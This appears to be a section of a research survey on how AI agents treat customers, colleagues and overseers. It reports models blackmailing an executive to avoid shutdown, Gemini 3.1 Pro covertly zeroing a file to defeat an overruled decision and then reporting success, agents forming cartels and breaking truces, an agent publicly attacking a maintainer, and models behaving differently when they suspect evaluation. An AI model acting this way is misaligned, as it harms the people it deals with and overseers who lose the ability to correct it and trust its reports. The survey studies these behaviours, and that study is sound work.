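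Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Their emails are stronger evidence. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high.

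Agents also betrayed each other after forming cartels. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes an Arena run in which three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per bottle sold at the location. A seller that takes all the customers at $2.14 earns 64 cents, nearly three times as much. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the six runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

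These agents can ask, promise, threaten and apologise, and they predict people's reactions well enough to get discounts. But customers and suppliers affect the score only through the bank balance. In this setting, being able to talk to people gives the agents more ways to take advantage of them.

Agents could also score well without being ruthless. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena, where Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), citing OpenAI's Sam Altman, calls GPT-5.5's approach "clean tactics". Altman had an obvious interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Fable 5 started cartels and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

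Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors, and its business mistakes explain this better than its honesty does. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its Coke price well above competitors' prices even when nobody was buying.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents ordinary requests from users instead of a score to maximise. They compared a single agent that acted for every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users shared something that could not satisfy all of them:

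- an overnight budget for running researchers' AI jobs
- the time left to merge software fixes before a release
- the calendar of a fully booked clinic
- a group food order, restaurant reservation or trip booking

The table compares the two arrangements for two Claude models in the first three settings. Agents in the teams could message each other.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
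|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

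A single agent can see every user's wishes, and its job is to serve them all. When each user has their own agent, the other users are third parties to that agent. Teams of agents could therefore do worse than a single agent because each agent knows less or because it gives other users less weight.

In the group bookings, much of what looked like disregard for other people occurred because the agent had not read the request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent it, but the message reached its context before it paid in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% without the block.

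Even when the request had arrived in time, the agents honoured it in only 56–68% of runs. In most runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing a dish somebody had asked for.

In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts and still failed the urgent patient. Many offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This may have spared the routine patient some inconvenience, but the urgent patient needed to be seen that day. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. This was higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions.

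When many researchers shared the budget for AI jobs, most of their agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score measures the total value of the completed work. As with the apple-gathering agents, the total can be high even when some individuals are treated badly, such as a researcher whose job disappears overnight.

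*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents share a computing queue. The first agent has just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline when the second arrives. The newcomer cannot run anything unless the first agent gives up places in the queue. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so, followed by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less willing, although the gap between the highest and lowest was only 17 percentage points.

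The models ranked very differently when tested on whether they would comfort another agent after a hostile code review. Opus 4.8 did this most often and Grok almost never did. Offering comfort therefore poorly predicts whether a model will give up its place in a queue. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when it had to give up less to help, as would be expected of a planner that gives a fixed weight to others' interests. But Claude and Gemini favoured members of their own model families, so a single weight for everybody would not describe them well. All the recipients in these tests were AI systems, and the models might treat people better or worse.

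### Playing a role

Bluffing in poker isn't dishonest, because it is part of the game. The same might be true of deception by an agent ordered to do whatever it takes to make money from fictional customers. Some simulations assign the manipulative role explicitly. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) instructed 100 agents to talk 150 others into passing advertising billboards in a simulated New York. These agents' manipulation shows what they can do when told to, not what they are inclined to do. The targets' behavior is more informative, because they rejected more than 90% of direct suggestions to go to a billboard, yet even after the most protective round of training, 70.7% of them ended up visiting one.

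The studies that varied the agents' instructions found large effects. A moral prompt reduced harm in MACHIAVELLI, and a description of guilt cut Gemini's use of the forbidden grid from 47% of turns to 5% when power was plentiful. Opus 5 repeatedly broke truces in the Arena, where it had to outperform its rivals to avoid shutdown, but never stopped another user's jobs in Paliskara and colleagues' tests. Those tasks are very different, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the Arena's instructions caused much of the ruthlessness there.

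However, instructions can't explain why models given the same ones behave differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku left the grid alone under the prompt that Qwen 2.5 72B violated dozens of times. Cassel and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models to design experiments that could distress other AI systems. The models added more safeguards when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when they called it safety research or gave no reason, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A prompt can evidently change how considerate all the models are without removing the differences between them.

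Andon Labs searched the models' written reasoning for suspicions that they were in a simulation and found them often. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes used the suspicion to excuse misconduct, but at other times it avoided collusion because colluding was "probably against the rules" and it might be penalized in the simulation.

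Fable 5 still objected to some misconduct in the simulation. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", though it later proposed a price-fixing deal in the same run. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it misbehaved only because the victims weren't real, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect. Another possibility is that its training covered outright fraud more thoroughly than price agreements between vending machines.

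None of this reasoning shows what the models would have done if they had believed the customers were real. Mohammadi and Yavari varied the amount of power and the moral prompts, and Li and colleagues varied how much the prompt said about other agents, but neither study varied whether the agents believed the setting was real. One way to do so would be to suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated, as in tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Doing this during a year of vending could show how many refunds went unpaid because the model believed nobody was owed anything.

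Even if the agents were only playing a role, that would offer limited reassurance. The owner of a real vending machine could easily give an agent the same instruction to maximise its bank balance. An agent that sees its customers only as emails and account entries also has few ways to check that they exist, so it could mistake a real business for a test and leave a real customer without a refund.

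## People who stand in the way of a language model's task

In the vending simulations, an agent's misconduct harms whichever customers and suppliers it happens to deal with. In other cases, a particular person decides whether the agent can continue its task. The agent can accept that person's decision or argue against it openly. Either way, they remain free to decide. It can also go around them by acting so that their decision has no effect, or pressure them by making things worse for them if they stick to their decision. Or it can use a person by getting them to do something it can't do itself.

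A robot can go around somebody in a corridor by modeling them only as an obstacle. But to pressure somebody, an agent needs a model of how they will respond, because a threat helps the agent only if the person is likely to give in.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a study of what they called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent harms the organisation it works for to preserve itself or pursue a goal. They tested sixteen models in simulated companies. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. The model manages email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and has a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to shut it down and replace it, and that he is having an affair. In some versions, it also reads that colleagues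 have tried and failed to change his mind.

Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers also tested a goal conflict without the threat of replacement. They had an apparent competitor ask for confidential documents, and sharing them would serve the model's goal but not the company's. They told the model that refusing would not lead to its replacement.

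| Replacement threatened? | Goal conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Five models from different companies blackmailed Johnson in 79–96% of runs |
| Yes | No, the successor shares the model's goal | Models still resorted to blackmail |
| No | Yes | All sixteen models leaked documents at least sometimes, from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99–100% for several others |
| No | No | No blackmail, and one leak in a hundred runs by Llama 4 Maverick |

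Either condition was therefore enough to produce harmful behaviour. The second row is surprising if the models were acting only to achieve their goal, since a successor with the same goal could achieve it just as well. But in one run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that Johnson's assurance about the successor "cannot be verified". An agent that doubts its successor will pursue the same goal has a reason to resist replacement, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

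In a more contrived scenario, Johnson is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to emergency services. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

As in the corridor example, a constraint would rule out blackmail however much the agent stood to gain, whereas if the agent only gave weight to Johnson's interests, a large enough gain could outweigh them. The researchers tried something like a constraint by telling the models not to jeopardise human safety or use personal affairs as leverage. The blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so the instruction worked more like a heavier weight than a constraint.

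### What the models wrote about the executive

In much of the published reasoning, the model notices that blackmail is wrong and decides to do it anyway. Grok 3 Beta called its plan "risky and unethical", then justified it by citing the threat to its existence and the lack of time. In an example in the appendix of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the model acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but adds that the stakes are high. In one passage, GPT-4.5 settles on the "best strategic move" without raising any ethical objection.

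Even the passages that mention ethics contain nothing about what exposure would do to Johnson or his family. They mention a rule against blackmail, and his private life appears as the reason a threat would work. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that, after further training, refuses to blackmail him. Its reasoning includes both that the evidence "could destroy his marriage" and that using it would violate his privacy.

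The researchers chose these quotations, so the quotations can't show how often models left out the executive's interests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives counts from a simplified version of the scenario. An automated classifier found moral content in 57% of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and 35% of Grok-4's. But moral content can be about a rule or the company rather than the executive. In one example, Opus 4 called the affair a personal matter that could "create instability in leadership if exposed", which is mainly a concern about the company.

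Models that aren't under threat also leave people out of their reasoning. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave four models a hundred everyday dilemmas and asked them to think step by step. The models named at most one affected party in 15–31% of their answers. When a prompt told them to list everyone affected and consider the consequences for each, that share fell to about 1% or less, though the answers became five to seven times as long. The models could usually identify the people affected, so without the prompt they had often not looked for them.

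A model's stated reasons may also have little effect on its choice. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning and measuring how the blackmail rate changed. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, while those that identified the affair as leverage or set out a plan had a larger one. This suggests that noticing the option of blackmail influenced the models' decisions more than the survival motive they gave.

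### Rates for later models

Hryszko ran the simplified scenario 200 times per model with neutral background information. Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or another form of coercion in 41.5% of runs, Grok-4 in 5.5%, Claude Opus 4 in 2% and GPT-4o in none. In the original study, Opus 4 had blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs. Hryszko suggests that developers' later safety measures may have helped, but the new scenario also asked for a single response instead of letting the model act over several turns. Because Opus 4 was in both studies, this change probably explains much of its lower rate.

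Hryszko also told the models that they had worked with the team for 18 months and that their colleagues trusted them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 19%, although its goal and available actions were the same.

Newer Claude models score much better on Anthropic's own tests. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Anthropic attributes the improvement largely to changes in training.

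A blackmail rate of zero is more reassuring about the scenarios tested than about others. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have blackmailed less because it recognised the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated.

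### Going around a manager and using a colleague

Lynch and colleagues also looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models from several companies. In one simulation, the agent works on a project that removes certain internal representations from an AI model. The agent has objected that this will leave the model unable to withdraw consent. The project lead, Maya, has overruled the objection and restricted where the agent can post.

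In the main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that if it cancelled the job, Maya and her colleagues would notice and restart it. So it replaced a file with zeros, which would make the job appear to run normally but change nothing. It then reported success, and disclosed what it had done only when Maya asked direct questions. Unlike a robot going around an obstacle, the model could get around Maya only by accurately predicting how she would react if she found out.

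Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs in total. Many of those ten models did interfere openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Open interference still overrides Maya's decision, but she can discover and reverse it.

In another simulation, an agent used a colleague to get around a restriction. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Atlas raised the problem with the team and then with the company's leaders, who said they had reviewed the evidence and were confident in the result. After the release, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It also couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies.

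Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher it had described in its private reasoning as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her evidence, told her that outsiders were relying on the result, and said that a question from her would "fit naturally" into their discussion. Jenny feared losing her job and being sued, but she eventually posted a question that Atlas had helped her write.

This is harder to judge than blackmail. Atlas warned Jenny of the risks, told her it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, and left the final decision to her. She also contacted it several times on her own initiative. Jenny was at least partly a party, in the sense used earlier. But Atlas kept giving her reasons to act after she had expressed fear, and she would bear most of the consequences. Its concern for the public was legitimate, so the case shows that an agent can use one person for the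 sake of others.

Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching, but they found that the agent itself disclosed confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs across thirteen models. They had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some details to particular models, so these figures don't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

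### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions to act on its own. According to Willison (2026), it submitted a small performance improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

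Shambaugh had reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of blog posts about the incident, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also written up this issue to give a beginner practice, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including.

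In a post of about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and said he had closed the submission because he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", as quoted by 404 Media. According to Shambaugh, the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of almost continuous activity by the agent. The agent published an apology later in that stretch but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post.

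The operator came forward anonymously some days later. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they told the agent to "act more professional" only after it reported negative reactions.

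The statement included the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down or let humans intimidate it, but also not to be an "asshole". Nothing in the file ordered the agent to retaliate against anyone. But some post about the rejection was predictable, because the operator had asked for frequent posts and had discouraged the agent from checking with them first.

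It is still uncertain who decided to make the post a personal attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote it without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The account wrote and coded at regular intervals for 59 hours, which few people could do, and this suggests that software was running it. The operator could still have sent a short message telling the agent to hit back.

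The operator's account is also impossible to verify. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding sentences suggest that the word "not" is missing. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" had entered the personality file, which the agent could edit, so the agent may have added that encouragement itself. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the incident can't be attributed to a particular model.

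Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. It did put pressure on him, but it differed from the blackmail at Summit Bridge. A blackmailer offers to keep damaging information secret in return for compliance. This agent published its accusations at once, so Shambaugh could not have prevented the harm by giving in. The agent may have hoped that readers would pressure him, or it may just have been blogging about its work in the combative style that its file encouraged.

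### Hundreds of thank-you emails

AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, gives language-model agents computers, a group chat and open-ended goals. According to Willison, the goal for Christmas Day 2025 was "Do random acts of kindness". The agents began sending thank-you notes to well-known programmers, none of whom had rejected anything from them. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious to receive one.

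The agents interpreted the goal as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", according to AI Village's own summary, quoted by It's FOSS. After two other recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents began designing ways to get people's consent, including a prototype opt-in platform. According to Gizmodo, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

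The agents' goal was to benefit other people, but they could complete what they understood as an act of kindness by sending an email, whether or not the recipient wanted it. They therefore treated the programmers as a means of meeting the target. Asking first would have reduced the number of completed acts, and emailing hundreds of strangers to ask would also have been an imposition. An opt-in platform avoids this problem by letting people approach the agents.

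### Few harmless options, or many

Critics of the blackmail study often object that the researchers left the models few alternatives. Salib acknowledges that the scenarios offered a choice between accepting shutdown and harming people, and that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The researchers included emails about colleagues' failed attempts at persuasion so that it would look useless. The models could always have accepted the shutdown without harming anyone, but the researchers had left them no harmless way to keep pursuing the goal.

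Giving models another option can greatly reduce blackmail. Hryszko cites a 2025 study by Gomez that added an externally governed escalation channel to the blackmail scenario. Across ten models, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. The high rates in the original scenario are therefore little evidence of what the same models would do in an office where they could appeal to somebody, but they do show what can happen if an appeal fails or there is nobody to appeal to. Gomez also found that two models sometimes used coercion when neither their goal nor their autonomy was under threat.

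The real incidents are useful evidence that agents can harm people even when no researcher has taken away their harmless options. MJ Rathbun could have asked about matplotlib's policy or worked on one of many other projects that needed help. The AI Village agents could have looked for people who had asked for help. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to get past a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was a third party to the test.

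But these incidents do not confirm the blackmail rates. The AI Village emails were a nuisance rather than a threat, and a human may have directed the attack on Shambaugh. When the blackmail study came out, its researchers said they had not seen agentic misalignment in real deployments. The later incidents show that related behaviour occurs outside simulations, but not how often. To estimate a rate for attacks like the one on Shambaugh, researchers would also need to know how often agents moved on after people refused their work, and news stories don't cover those cases.

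The known incidents are also a biased sample. Public attacks and unwanted emails become known because the people affected notice them and some have an audience. An agent that bypasses somebody, as Gemini did with Maya, may leave that person with no reason to suspect anything. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally with independent researchers involved. Logs of agents' actions could reveal some cases that the people affected never noticed, although an agent with enough access might be able to alter the logs.

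## Training language models to ask, talk and cooperate

In several of the cases described so far, an agent could have asked somebody a question and didn't. Ordinary training gives agents little reason to ask. The reward usually arrives at the end of a task, for instance when a program passes its tests, so asking a question isn't rewarded by itself. Asking also takes a turn, and turns are either penalized or limited in number. If the question saves somebody else trouble, the reward doesn't reflect that. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing what the training rewards. These methods change the model itself, whereas the simulated guilt in DECIDE-SIM adds text to an agent's prompt.

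### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that success is worth R, a question raises the probability of success by Δp, and asking it costs c. An agent that maximises its expected reward asks when

Δp × R > c

With invented figures of 1 for R and 0.10 for Δp, the agent asks if the question costs 0.05 but not if it costs 0.15. Now suppose that the question also spares another person a loss L, which the objective counts with weight λ. The condition becomes

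Δp × R + λ × L > c

If L is 0.10, the agent asks even at a cost of 0.15 once λ is above 0.5.

An agent may fail to learn to ask even when the benefit would justify the extra turn. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 attempts with the question and as many without it, whereas the penalty for the extra turn appears in every attempt that includes the question. An agent that plans must also estimate Δp, the gain in success rate from asking. If it is sure that it already knows what the user wants, it will estimate a gain close to zero and won't ask, however small the penalty.

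Asking for permission is a harder case, because it can lower the chance of success. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time if it goes ahead without asking and 70% if it asks first, because people sometimes refuse. Δp is then −0.20, so a reward for success alone favours never asking. The agent has a reason to ask only if its objective counts what people would lose when it goes ahead against their wishes, or forbids going ahead without their consent.

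### Noticing that something is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents ask for missing information when they need it. Experts removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database question, for example, is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, a language model that supplies a missing fact if the question targets it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

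Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps with its usual tools but 11% when it had only the task description and the simulated human. This makes the test more realistic than one where an agent can ask everything at the start.

The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (P), the share of questions that are relevant, with recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve:

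Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table shows results for the database tasks. A model passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
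| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

When they had to ask, none of these four models passed more than 10% of the programming tasks, while the newer GPT-5.5 passed 32%. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so the drop shows how often models miss necessary questions, not how often they would fail in ordinary work.

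The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs without noticing a gap in their knowledge, so making it easier to ask questions would probably not have helped them. Gemini asked many broad questions about databases. Claude sometimes had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it instead of asking. That pattern rests on only eight database failures, but it suggests that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills.

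Trinh and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. After training, the model asked more precise questions, found more gaps and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. These results are encouraging, but 30 tasks are too few to measure the gains precisely.

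The reward strongly favors asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. At that rate, a colleague would have to answer about six irrelevant questions for every useful one, and might want questions to be penalized more heavily.

How much to penalize an agent for asking a question also depends on which other agents need answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, do other work or ask the person. Once it has no other work left, the best policy depends on how many searches have failed, and two thresholds determine whether it should search again or ask.

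Suppose an agent gains 0.10 and loses 0.05 by asking a question, and the question delays four other agents, which lose 0.02 each. If the others' losses count as much as its own, the agent should not ask, because the total loss of 0.13 exceeds the gain. Giving more weight to others' losses can therefore lead an agent to ask fewer questions.

Two other approaches focus on the agent's uncertainty. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a smaller model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is high enough. In the paper's simulations, this fails if the smaller model's confidence is a poor guide to its success. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards each question by how much information the simulated user's reply provides, so the model gets feedback on each question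 before the task ends. However, a reply can be informative without being worth an interruption, for example if it settles a choice between two options that would both have been fine.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a model's replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation. After each candidate reply, software simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. That score has three parts:

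- how well the conversation achieves the user's goal
- a penalty for the amount of text, up to a limit of 1
- a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement, given by another language model

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model asked about such choices first. Its question scored lower than the code when the reward measured only immediate helpfulness, because a question doesn't solve the problem by itself. The question scored higher when the reward took the next two turns into account, because the reply led to a correct program.

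Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

| Measure in simulated conversations | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the intended text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Coding: average pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
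| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Interactivity improved most, but the training rewarded it directly, so the smaller gains on the tasks are more informative. The best evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The prompted model slowed people down, partly because it asked unnecessary questions.

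The trained model also asks unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it did not give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, the training helps only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. One participant also complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given it.

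### Simulated users and real ones

CollabLLM learned from a language model playing a user. Such models tend to cooperate and write clearly, while real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a model told to play a user. Another had learned to imitate the messages in a large collection of real conversations.

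In a study, 283 people preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitator to the original 58.1% of the time. In an earlier automated test based on real conversations, the role-player's assistant had a 55.4% win rate, but people did not notice this apparent gain. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help, whereas using a larger imitator produced a better assistant.

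Suh and colleagues' findings don't overturn CollabLLM's result, because CollabLLM's assistant did save real people time. Their study used a smaller assistant, a wider range of conversations and a different reward. But it shows that success with a role-playing user is poor evidence of success with people.

Simulated users may also fail to discourage flattery. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. An assistant trained on such feedback might never learn that people found its compliments hollow or its questions tiresome. In Wu and colleagues' study, a participant criticised the untrained assistant because it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", a complaint that a simulated user might not have made.

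Feedback from simulators can also miss differences between people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that tests with simulated users hide demographic disparities. An assistant could improve on average while becoming harder for some groups to use, and the developer might not find out.

### Giving credit to single remarks

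SOTOPIA is a simulated environment in which two agents with private goals talk to each other, for instance to negotiate or collaborate. A language model scores each agent on whether it achieved its goal and on six other dimensions, including its relationship with the other agent and what it learned. Because these scores cover the whole conversation, it is hard to tell which remarks helped.

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read complete conversations and rate each remark's contribution from 0 to 1. They multiplied this rating by the conversation's score, so a remark rated 0.5 earns 4 in a conversation that scores 8 but only 1 in a conversation that scores 2. They did this for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put the three results on a common scale and averaged them.

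A second model learned to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point. Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o, then used the second model's predictions to train it further through reinforcement learning.

On the hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model's average goal score was 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. For the training to help, GPT-4o had to read the whole conversation before rating each remark. With another partner, the model scored 7.81 when trained on those ratings, but only 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each remark without knowing what came later, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone.

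The next table compares GPT-4o's scores for three training methods with scores from human judges.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human judges' goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters also scored the model higher than the earlier method, but the improvement was about half as large as in GPT-4o's ratings. Adding rewards for relationship and knowledge raised the score GPT-4o gave by 0.60 and the score people gave by only 0.09. The trained model may therefore have learned partly to use language that GPT-4o rates as socially skilled. Yu and colleagues argue against this because the gains persisted with five different judge models and five partners. That rules out a quirk of one judge, but several language models could favor the same expressions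 of concern.

Yu and colleagues included a reward for the relationship between the two agents because it helped the trained agent reach its own goal, although such a reward seems to make the other agent's feelings count. An agent rewarded only for relationships got a goal score of 7.24, about the same as one rewarded only for goals. Being pleasant evidently helps an agent reach its goals, and a relationship score can reward flattery as well as kindness.

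The method can also reward deception. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better deal. If it does, the claim earns credit when its contribution is rated. SOTOPIA has separate scores for keeping secrets and following social rules, but the final method used three other scores.

### Leaving decisions to the person

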